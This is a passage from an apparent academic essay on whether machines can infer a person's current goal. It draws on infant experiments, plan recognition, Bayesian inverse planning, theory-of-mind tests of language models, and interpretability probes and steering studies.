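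Binz and colleagues proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and treated its success as a sign that it works somewhat as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the model performs remarkably well and reports that its internal activity seems to have come closer to patterns in human behaviour during training, but raises theoretical concerns about this interpretation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about the limits of prediction as explanation.

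The objection is that a system can predict what people will do without capturing why they do it, which is a version of Dr Decode's complaint about the table of falling objects. Suppose Centaur predicts that someone who has just lost a bet will switch to the other option. It may represent that losing makes people cautious, or only that a switch usually follows a loss in the records. These lead to different predictions when the person has a reason to stay, such as knowing that the first option pays out next time. Success with changed stories is some evidence that the model hasn't just memorized the records, but it doesn't show that the model represents anyone's reasons.

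Experiments also leave out much of what makes people hard to understand. In most of them, the researcher tells participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible. Predicting their choices then means predicting how they pursue a known goal, whereas the clerk has to work out what the goal is.

Centaur's developers trained it to match people's choices, without giving it any desire to win the points those people were trying to win. If it can still predict what people will do next, then prediction, at least, doesn't require sharing their goals. The critics' objection that Centaur doesn't explain why people choose as they do doesn't weaken this point, because wanting the points wouldn't provide that explanation.

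### Where likeness matters

The most plausible condition for working out what someone wants now and what they will do about it is that the machine's goals overlap enough with theirs. Davidson's argument requires about that much overlap, and the clerk and the swindler both have it. The machine has to know how people's goals are organised, but its own can be organised differently.

How the machine's own goals are organised matters more when it has to choose for someone. Suppose the traveller's train is cancelled and she tells the machine, "Just sort something out." It can book a cheap bus that leaves at five in the morning, or a hotel and a comfortable train at ten. She hasn't said how she weighs money against sleep, so the machine needs some way to rank them. If it uses its own ranking, that ranking should resemble hers. Its ranking may also shift with the task, as in the experiments of Trhlik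 and colleagues. The same machine might then book the bus when drafting a formal itinerary and the hotel in a casual chat. It could instead use her ranking, if it had learned it from her earlier journeys or asked her.

A similar organisation of goals may also matter for the kind of understanding Grimm describes, in which one person sees the good in what another wants. A listener who also gives up comforts for family may find it easier to see why the traveller would take the five o'clock bus to reach her brother. Even there, being like people in general helps only to a limited extent. The adults in Cahalan's study did worse with teenagers whose tastes were more varied, and improved by learning from each answer. A machine with typically human priorities would likewise start with good guesses about a typical traveller and have to revise them for one who likes night buses.

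## What behaviour shows that a machine has worked out a person's current goal

A machine that starts with good guesses about typical travellers must still find out what a particular traveller wants now, which is the third proposed condition. A machine's replies can make it seem to have done this when it hasn't, as the template's do, so a useful test is one the template would fail.

Infants can't say what they think another person wants, so psychologists have long designed experiments that infer it from the infants' behaviour. These experiments compare situations that look almost the same but differ in the person's goal.

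### Reaching, failing and dropping things

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published experiments in which infants watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the infants lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys. The person then reached either to the left, where the ball now was, or to the right for the bear. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the same place for a different toy, as Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*.

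If the infants had only learned where the arm goes, the new path should have surprised them more. To test whether anything touching a toy would draw attention to it, Woodward replaced the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size, and nine-month-olds no longer showed the pattern. Six-month-olds didn't show it either when the object had digits that closed around the toy. But infants can also attribute goals to things other than people. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review, reports studies in which infants from six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot.

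Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that a person who takes the bear in this display may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and that researchers usually assume infants see the person as wanting the bear. Putting a new toy beside the bear would help to distinguish the two, since someone who merely dislikes the ball has no reason to keep choosing the bear. Similarly, a traveller who picks the 6:15 train over the 5:40 may like the later train, or she may want to avoid someone on the earlier one.

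*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-olds can identify a goal that they never see anyone reach. The experiment used five specially made objects, so no child could have played with them before. In one demonstration, an adult tried to pull a small dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off the end. In another, he tried to press a button with a stick and missed. He repeated each failed attempt three times, without showing frustration or saying what he wanted, and then gave the object to the child. Other children saw him succeed, saw him handle the object without trying to do anything, or received it with no demonstration. Each group had ten children, and each child had a turn with all five objects.

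| What the children saw | Turns in which they did the intended act |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 38 of 50 |
| The adult trying and failing | 40 of 50 |
| The adult handling the object aimlessly | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

Children who only copied what they saw would have let their own hands slip. Children this age do copy pointless movements, since nine of the ten who saw the aimless handling reproduced some of it. The group without a demonstration shows that the objects alone weren't enough to prompt the intended act, and the group that saw aimless handling shows that an adult's interest in the object wasn't enough either. The children who saw failures took about five seconds on average to do the intended act, and Meltzoff saw no period of trial and error in the recordings.

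In a second experiment, 30 children watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart and 30 watched a mechanical device make similar movements with pincers. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 10% of the second did. Meltzoff concluded that the children saw a goal in the person's movements but not in the machine's. However, no group watched the device succeed, so children may just be less inclined to do anything after watching a machine.

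Psychologists also disagree about whether the task measures a grasp of intentions or of desires. According to *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children*, a desire only has to be fulfilled, but an intention has to be carried out. The difference can matter to a helper. A traveller practising her French may intend to buy her ticket in French. If the clerk switches to English, she gets the ticket she wanted but doesn't do what she intended.

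A child can also show a grasp of someone's goal by helping. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 children aged 18 months in situations where an adult had a problem. There were ten such situations, each with a matched control in which nearly the same thing happened but posed no problem. In one, the adult accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it in vain, while in the control he threw it down on purpose. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines inside, while in the control he bumped into them while trying to lift the magazines on top. Each child saw five problems and five controls.

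In six of the ten situations, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the adult had a problem. A child who just enjoys fetching things or opening doors would do so in both versions. The children usually acted within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or spoken. Warneken (2009) reports that infants begin to help in this way at about 14 months, several months after they can recognise the goal of a reach.

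Failures to help are harder to interpret. Three young chimpanzees helped reliably when a person was reaching for something, but not in other situations. They may not have recognised what the person wanted, or may not have cared. Warneken and Tomasello favour the first explanation, because an outstretched arm makes a goal easy to see. Similarly, a language model that doesn't mention the platform may have missed the person's goal, or its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short.

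### From scripts to plans

Some of the first programs that dealt with people's goals were designed to understand stories. Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson set out the theory behind them in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). A *script* describes what usually happens in a familiar situation, in order, and the roles people play in it. A script for a station might include arriving, checking the time, buying a ticket, finding the platform and boarding. A program that matches a traveller's question to checking the time can also supply the information needed to find the platform. The programs that Searle criticised used scripts in the same way to infer that a man who stormed out of a restaurant hadn't eaten his hamburger.

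A script is no help when someone does something unusual, so Schank and Abelson proposed *plans*, which draw on general knowledge about how people get what they want. In one of their examples, John knows that his wife's operation will be expensive, thinks of his Uncle Harry, and reaches for the phone book. No standard routine covers this, but a reader can work out that John needs money, that a relative might lend it, and that John has to find his uncle's number to ask.

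The two methods produce different behaviour only when a case departs from the routine. Suppose a woman asks when the Montreal train leaves because she left her umbrella on it this morning. A program with only the station script will send her to platform 7, which happens to be right. But it won't tell her that the train is already there with its doors open, or that the lost property office may have her umbrella.

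Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, explain that the program that played a railway clerk in the late 1970s reversed the rules by which people construct plans. People choose an action for its effects, so a listener can infer that someone who wants to do an action plausibly wants its effects. Such rules give a chain of inferences when applied to the question about the Montreal train.

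1. The traveller has asked the clerk to tell her the departure time.
2. If he tells her, she will know the time, so she plausibly wants to know it.
3. Knowing the time would help her to board, so she plausibly wants to board.
4. To board, she has to know the platform, and she may not, so the clerk tells her.

None of these steps is certain, and several rules usually apply at once, so the program rated the possible interpretations for plausibility. It had to because the same sentence can serve different goals. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time. But a parent leaving a child at the station may want only a yes or no, to be sure the child knows.

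Speakers also intend listeners to make some of these inferences and not others. Perrault and Allen describe a customer who asks a shop assistant where the steaks are. The assistant offers to fetch them by asking how many he wants, although the customer may have meant to get them himself. Most people who ask "Can you pass the salt?" intend the listener to work out that they want the salt. The traveller probably didn't intend the clerk to work out that she needed the platform number. His answer is better evidence that he worked out her goal than passing the salt would be, because he can't have been following a convention about what her words request.

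The program's success is weaker evidence than the clerk's, because its designers had chosen a setting where conversations were short and people had only a few goals. Ringle (1982), in *What Can Philosophy Contribute To The Study Of Natural Language Processing?*, argues that a system with such a narrow job probably doesn't need genuine understanding, because its designers can anticipate what people will type and write fixed rules for handling it. He thinks systems will have to process what people mean only when the input becomes too varied for that. Schank and a colleague, Christopher Riesbeck, had gone further and argued that programs also have to simulate the human process of understanding. Ringle answers that chemists can make urea, a substance the body produces, by an artificial process, and that nobody has shown understanding to be different. He is writing about language, but his point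 about narrow systems also applies to goals. A machine's success is stronger evidence that it has worked out a person's goal when its designers couldn't have foreseen that goal.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

A list of plausible interpretations doesn't say how confident the clerk should be in each, or how much he should change his mind when the traveller does something unexpected. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, provide a way to calculate both. In *inverse planning*, an observer infers a person's goal from her actions by asking which goal would make those actions sensible. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

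P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was before she acted, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act as she did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the goals must be scaled to add up to 1.

The observer also needs to know how people with a given goal behave. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the cheapest way to get what they want. In its simplest form,

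P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−cost)

where the cost is the total effort of reaching the goal if one starts with that action. A more general version multiplies the cost by a number that says how reliably the person picks the cheapest option.

Suppose a traveller is standing in the middle of the station hall, and the clerk thinks she is boarding a train with probability 0.6 and meeting someone with probability 0.4. Boarding would take her to departures and meeting someone to arrivals. If she moves in the right direction for her goal, it will cost her 4 steps in all, and if she moves in the wrong direction first, it will cost 6. The probability that she starts in the right direction is

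exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.88

and the probability that she starts in the wrong one is about 0.12. Now she moves towards departures. The two goals score

boarding: 0.88 × 0.6 ≈ 0.528

meeting: 0.12 × 0.4 ≈ 0.048

so the probability that she is boarding rises to 0.528 / (0.528 + 0.048), or about 0.92.

Then she turns and moves towards arrivals. To keep the example simple, the costs stay the same. If the clerk assumes that her goal can't have changed, the two moves cancel out and the probability of boarding returns to exactly 0.60. But she might have received a message that her sister is arriving. Suppose people switch between these goals with probability 0.1 between one move and the next. Before the second move, the probability that she is boarding is then

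0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 ≈ 0.83

and her move towards arrivals reduces it to

(0.12 × 0.83) / (0.12 × 0.83 + 0.88 × 0.17) ≈ 0.40

The clerk should now think it more likely that she is meeting someone.

The difference grows with the length of the history. If she makes five moves towards departures and then two towards arrivals, a clerk who assumes a fixed goal will still be more than 99% sure that she is boarding. A clerk who allows for changes will put the probability at about 12%. The first clerk has summarised her past moves well but is no longer tracking her current goal. A machine that gives every message in a long conversation equal weight would make the same mistake.

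### Whether people infer goals this way

Baker and colleagues compared such calculations with people's judgements. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The researchers told them the dot was an alien heading for one of them. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. When the alien went round the solid wall, people thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they thought B was less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Someone who attended only to the path could not have made this distinction, because the two cases differed only in the options the alien had passed up.

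The researchers compared four ways of calculating the goal. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each calculation and people's judgements, where 1 is perfect.

| Assumption about the goal | Judging as the dot moves | Looking back |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
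| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One final goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The calculation that allowed for changing goals did best in both experiments, but the crude rule in the last row, which uses only the latest move, did almost as well. On most paths the two give similar answers. They differ when the latest move fits two goals equally well and only the earlier path favours one of them. In those cases people used the earlier path and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the crude rule the two were about equally likely. An average over many easy cases can therefore hide the difference between working out a goal and following a rule of thumb.

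These experiments also leave out much of what a clerk has to deal with. The participants knew the three possible goals in advance, and the calculations assume that the alien knows the whole maze. Suppose the Montreal train has moved to platform 3 and the traveller walks to platform 7. A calculation that assumes she knows about the change will give a low probability that she is going to Montreal. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller version in which a person's beliefs depend on what she has been able to see. This version would have to work out her goal and beliefs together, which is much harder because different combinations can explain the same walk.

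### Stories about what people think

Researchers usually test language models with written stories about what people believe and want. Many of these tests come from psychology, where they measure theory of mind. Passing one requires working out what someone thinks, but not caring about it. The review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* makes the same distinction between theory of mind and empathy.

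*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and models from the LLaMA2 family with 1,907 people on a battery of such tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did badly at recognising a *faux pas*, in which someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. LLaMA2 did better than people on the *faux pas* test.

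Both results were misleading. In the standard stories, the speaker never knows the relevant fact. LLaMA2 seemed biased towards saying that people don't know things, which is always the right answer in these stories. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, LLaMA2's advantage disappeared. GPT-4 could work out what was likely but tended not to commit to an answer. A battery containing only the standard stories would have ranked the two models the wrong way round.

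Small changes to a story can also reveal how a model reaches its answers. In Ullman's experiments, GPT-3.5 answered wrongly when the person could see into a transparent bag, and also when the person couldn't read the label and so couldn't be misled by it. Language models' training text probably includes the classic tests and discussions of them, so a correct answer to a familiar story may show only that the model was trained on something similar. This problem doesn't arise with 18-month-olds.

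A model can also give the right answer about what someone knows and then fail to apply it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *SimpleToM*. In one of their stories, Mary picks up a closed tube of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. The researchers ask a model three things:

- whether Mary knows about the mould;
- whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould;
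- if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

GPT-4o almost always correctly identified that someone in Mary's position was unaware of the problem. But it correctly predicted what such people would do only 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, and correctly judged their behaviour only 15.3% of the time. It mostly judged people unreasonable for not acting on facts they couldn't have known. When the researchers gave it its own earlier answer about what the person knew and prompted it to reason about the person's state of mind, its accuracy rose to 93.5% for predictions and 94.7% for judgements.

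So GPT-4o had the information it needed, but often didn't use it unless prompted. A machine with this weakness might say, if asked, that the traveller thinks her train is at platform 7, but not tell her that the train has moved when she leaves for that platform. The second and third questions are closer to a clerk's job, because he has to act on what travellers believe without anyone asking him what that is.

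*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement about theory of mind test results to an unclear standard. Some researchers want models to behave as people do, and others want them to carry out the same computations. A model that made the same mistakes as people would do well by the first standard, but it could have used different computations. Hu and colleagues add that many tests don't measure theory of mind alone. For example, a model can fail a test with a long story about who moved what where because it lost track of the objects.

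GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model may well answer all three questions about Mary correctly. But a high score on a known set of stories is hard to interpret, because machines' abilities are more uneven than people's. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) recommends testing AI with methods developed for infants, animals and patients, but argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

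Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Understanding Is a Process* that no single test can show that one agent understands another. They recommend a series of probes that follow up each failure, as a teacher asks a pupil to show how she reached a wrong answer. That seems right, but their claim that only language can provide such probes is harder to accept. The children in Meltzoff's experiment pulled a dumbbell apart, which showed without words what they thought the adult was trying to do. SimpleToM also gives us a reason to distrust what a machine says about a person's state of mind until we have seen what the machine does.

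### Wishes that nobody has stated

The stories used in these tests contain all the information the model needs. But a traveller at a station desk may not say what she wants, and the machine then has to decide whether to guess or ask.

The probabilities from inverse planning can help the machine decide whether to ask or answer. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the traveller's time and a question takes one. If the probability that she is boarding is 60%, guessing will lose her 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average, so the machine should ask. At 92%, guessing will lose her only 0.8 minutes, so it should answer. If she then turns towards arrivals and the probability falls to 40%, it should ask. A machine that never asked would often be wrong, and one that always asked would be tiresome and wouldn't show that it could work anything out.

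In *UserBench* (2025), Qian and colleagues tested whether models find out what people want. The models planned trips for simulated users, who started with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually and often indirectly. A user might mention an early meeting instead of asking for a flight the evening before. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking about them.

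*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues, measures how receiving a request bit by bit affects models' performance, separately from how difficult the request is. The researchers divided complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. They tended to guess at a full solution too early and keep relying on it after later messages had shown it was wrong. The clerk who assumes a fixed goal makes a similar mistake, remaining sure that the traveller is boarding although she is now walking towards arrivals.

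Many of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested in 2026 had a related difficulty when the goal of their simulated fund changed, but the instructions stated the new goal, so the models didn't have to work it out. A traveller at the station who stops asking about trains and starts asking what time the cafés close may have changed her goal and given up on the 6:15, or she may just be hungry.

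Simulated users make these tests possible because the researchers write the users' preferences and can check the machine's answers against them. But simulated users have complete preferences from the start, whereas real travellers often decide what they want only when they hear the options. Some wouldn't recognise their own preferences in a list someone else wrote. A machine could therefore do well with simulated users and still be bad at helping a real person decide.

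### What a convincing test must include

A test of whether a machine has worked out a person's current goal should have at least these features:

- A goal that the machine hasn't been told, and that the testers know from something other than the machine's answer. They might ask travellers privately beforehand, or see which train they board.
- Pairs of cases in which people say or do the same thing for different reasons, such as two people who ask about the Montreal train when only one is boarding it. There should also be pairs in which people want the same thing but ask for it differently.
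- Controls in which the usual help would be wrong. If the machine also offers to return a timetable that someone has deliberately thrown away, it is probably following a habit.
- People with false beliefs, so that the machine has to keep what they want apart from what they wrongly think will get it.
- A task in which the machine has to act on the goal without a reminder. Describing the goal correctly when asked is not enough.
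- Changes of goal, some announced and some not, mixed with detours that only look like changes. A machine that ignores all new evidence will miss the changes, and one that follows only the latest message will be misled by the detours.
- An opportunity to ask questions, with a penalty for those that a perceptive person wouldn't need to ask.
- New situations that the designers didn't foresee, together with changes of wording that should make no difference.
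- People doing the same task under the same conditions. Human clerks also misjudge what travellers want, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether the machine's mistakes count against it.

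## What can be read from inside the machine

A machine that passed all these tests would satisfy people who think sensible behaviour is enough. Those who also require the right inner workings would still want to find the internal state that represents the traveller's wish to board, and check whether the reply depends on it. Researchers can look for such a state in a language model because they can record every number it computes. Companies rarely give outsiders that access to their best models, so most such studies use small models that anyone can download.

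### How a probe works

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer, bringing in information from earlier words. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, the numbers for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. By the end of the traveller's message, the numbers may also reflect what she wants. Researchers could try to read this with a probe, the kind of classifier that recovered the Othello board. To build one for boarding, they would take these steps:

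1. Collect conversations with travellers whose goals they know, some boarding a train and some meeting one, and run them through the model.
2. Record the numbers in one layer at the same point in each conversation, such as the end of the traveller's last message.
3. Label each record "boarding" or "meeting".
4. Train the classifier to give each number a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for boarding and low for meeting.
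5. Test it on new conversations, preferably with different wording and topics.

The classifier converts the weighted sum s into a probability:

P(boarding) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the layer had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with classifier weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Then s = (1.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) = 2.5, and the probability of boarding is about 92%.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes of this kind to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They found no suitable collection of real conversations with these labels, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of each kind. They then added "I think the age of this user is" in the chatbot's voice, or the equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the 5,120 numbers at the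 end of that sentence. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held out of training.

The added sentence may have prompted the model to make an inference it wouldn't have made just to answer the user. But a second set of probes, which read the model's internal numbers at the end of the user's own last message, was still right 91% to 96% of the time.

The probes were less accurate with real people. When 19 volunteers used the chatbot, the probes were right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Over whole conversations, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

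### Why a probe is not enough

Freeborn warned that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it in its reply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can also pick up something that only correlates with the fact it is supposed to read.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene. In the example with two numbers, they could subtract twice the weights:

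(2, 1) − 2 × (1.5, −0.5) = (−1, 2)

The weighted sum is now −1.5 − 1 = −2.5, so the probe gives boarding a probability of 8%. This result is guaranteed because the researchers used the probe's own weights to make the change. They don't know in advance whether the machine will now give the traveller an arrival time.

Interventions based on probes often have very little effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) attributes this to probes learning to rely partly on activity that has little effect on the rest of the network. When probes were restricted to the activity with the largest effects, they detected concepts almost as well and were much better at changing what the model wrote.

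Chen, Wu and colleagues' interventions changed the network's answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they pushed the network's activity towards one kind of user and then towards a contrasting kind, and GPT-4 judged which answer went with which user. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, where guessing would be right for half. The probes that relied on the added sentence were slightly better at reading the attributes but worse at changing the answers, with 80% to 93% success.

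The model did not always use the information well. Asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. One man in the study kept getting suggestions for dresses because, as the probe showed, the model had wrongly classified him as a woman.

These early results come from one old model, and they concern what kind of person the user is. A machine could correctly identify the traveller as a middle-aged graduate and still have no information about whether she is boarding.

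### What a character believes and what is true

A machine that helps the traveller must keep her beliefs separate from what it has read on the departure board. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this separation in two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

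The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained one set of probes to read whether the statement was true and another to read whether Noor would think so. They probed Mistral's *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

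Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in various directions and asked the models what the character believed. The table gives Mistral's accuracy.

| Change to the network | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Random direction | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
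| Away from "it is true" | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 66% | 85% | 58% |

Random directions failed, which shows that disturbing the network was not enough to change its answers. The last row shows that the model could use the difference between the character's belief and the facts, though by default it mostly didn't. The evidence from DeepSeek is weaker. The same kind of change raised its accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. The change seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that people are mistaken.

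Zhu and colleagues labelled the examples for their truth probes by what was true in the story, so the probes may be reading only that. They describe the probes as reading the model's own belief, which is a natural description if the model accepts whatever the story says. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, a 2025 study of models that process video, found attention heads that separate the two perspectives in a similar way. In both studies, the beliefs belong to characters the model is told about, not to the person it is helping.

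### Intentions and moods

The closest study of a user's current goal is *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), which is about people who show a chatbot something they have made. Some want recognition and others want criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that differed only in the words before a shared ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender said they were proud of the birdhouse, and the other asked for blunt criticism.

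Each goal had eight phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't succeed by recognising particular words. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right, about the same as guessing. In all six models, from four families, the probe got 100% right at its best layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose from 74% in an early layer to 100% in a later one, which suggests that the network computes the goal in stages.

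In another set of messages, the senders only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going in a portfolio. The probes were right 87% to 95% of the time, but here counting words was right 65% of the time, so some of the probes' success may come from vocabulary.

The models did not always act on the information they had. When people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B respected this in only 65% of its replies and offered unwanted feedback in the rest. Pushing its activity in the direction associated with wanting recognition raised the share to 98%. Telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share to 45%. Two other models improved in the same way, while the remaining three already respected the wish in 82% to 93% of replies, so they had less room to change.

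Kwon compared the effect with that of 48 random directions of the same size. Across 24 messages, pushing Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced 14 more replies with feedback than pushing it towards recognition. The largest difference from a random direction was 13, so the evidence that this direction is special is not overwhelming. The push also reduced the share of people who got criticism when they had asked for it, from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a further test, a probe could detect fairly well whether people wanted support or solutions, but changing that goal inside the model had no more effect than a random push.

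Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a general picture of the user. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions about the people in about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, covering 13 attributes that included mood and whether the person's intentions were good. They then trained a state of 128 numbers so that a second copy of the model, given this state but not the conversation, would give the same answers as the first.

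In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the compact state altered the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. Answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Some of these changes may be sensible, since revising a guess about a person's income might also mean revising one about their education, but they also suggest that the intervention is imprecise. Changing the inferred intention affected how often the model refused the same request.

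Holmov and colleagues also found that high probe scores can be misleading. Probes trained on messages in which users stated their attributes outright, or gave stereotyped cues, scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but about 0.4 on natural conversations.

Anthropic's researchers have studied the internal activity of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had it write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the typical activity for each. To check that these patterns reflect more than vocabulary, they changed one digit of the dose in a message from someone who feels great after taking a painkiller and wants more. The pattern for terror was stronger in the later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user isn't frightened, so the pattern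 reflects how alarming the situation is rather than how the user feels.

The researchers then varied the emotions of two speakers independently and found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The patterns weren't specific to the user or the assistant, and they were much the same when the speakers were just "Person 1" and "Person 2". The machine would represent the traveller's anxiety as the current speaker's emotion while she is typing, and as the other speaker's once it starts to reply.

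### Four requirements for a current goal

A study that claims to have found a representation of the traveller's current goal should show four things about the internal state.

- *It varies with the goal and not only with the wording.* Different questions from people who are boarding should produce the same state, and the same question from someone who is meeting a train should produce a different one.
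- *It updates when the goal changes.* If the traveller writes that her sister is coming to her instead, the state should change from boarding to meeting, although her earlier messages are still in the conversation.
- *It stays distinct from the model's own task.* Suppose the railway has instructed the machine to sell first-class upgrades, and the traveller wants the cheapest seat. The machine has to represent her goal separately from its own.
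- *It guides the response.* Changing the state should change the help she gets in the way researchers predict, and random changes of the same size should not.

None of the five main studies tested whether the state updates when a person's goal changes. They compare on the other requirements as follows.

| Study | What it read | Varies beyond wording | Distinct from the model's own state or task | Guides the response |
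|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | User's age, gender, education, status | Partly | Not tested | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Story character's belief | Partly | Yes, for beliefs | Yes, more clearly in Mistral |
| Holmov and colleagues | User's attributes, including intent and mood | Partly | Not tested | Yes, mainly in answers about the user |
| Kwon | Whether a sender wants recognition or criticism | Yes | Partly | Yes, in three of six models |
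| Sofroniew and colleagues | Speakers' emotions | Yes | Yes, for emotions | Shown for the model's own choices |

Kwon's study comes closest to showing that the model represents the user's goal separately from its own next action, but the evidence is partial. A state that seems to mean "this person wants recognition" might only mean "don't offer feedback", since the two usually go together. To separate them, Kwon found the direction that best predicts whether a reply contains feedback and measured its *cosine* with the direction for the user's goal, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was between 0.09 and 0.13, so the directions are largely separate. But the study didn't include cases where the model's task conflicted with what the user wanted, as would happen at a station desk that had upgrades to sell.

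The missing test of updating would be simple to run. Researchers could apply a probe after every message in conversations where some travellers change their plans and others merely ask about a café. But they would have to choose carefully where to look. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotional patterns follow the passage the model is processing, and they found no good evidence of a state that persists throughout a conversation. They trained a probe to find one, and it identified the correct emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But the passages in ordinary documents that it responded to most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The model may instead look back at earlier words when they are relevant, so it could still recover the traveller's goal when it writes its reply, even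 if a probe finds no trace of that goal while she is asking about coffee.

Engineers can also design a system to update its estimate of the user. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system that keeps an explicit estimate of the user's state. One part predicts how the state will change from one turn to the next, and another relates the state to what the user says. This resembles the clerk's calculation that allowed for the traveller changing her mind. We know where the estimate is in such a system, but we still have to show that it is accurate and that the replies depend on it.

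### What makes a state about this person

Even if a state met all four requirements, there would still be a philosophical question about what makes it represent this traveller rather than someone else who might have typed the same words. Chen, Grimm and colleagues raise this question with the example of an AI therapist whose state would be exactly the same if it had treated Alex's double, Alex B., instead of Alex. A probe can't settle which of them the state is about, because its readings would be the same either way.

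Some philosophers would say that what a state is about depends on its history. On this view, the name "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects our use of it to him. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes seems like water but has a different chemical make-up. Someone there could be in the same internal state as a person on Earth yet mean something different by "water", because they have only dealt with the other liquid. By the same reasoning, the therapist's state is about Alex because Alex's sessions produced it.

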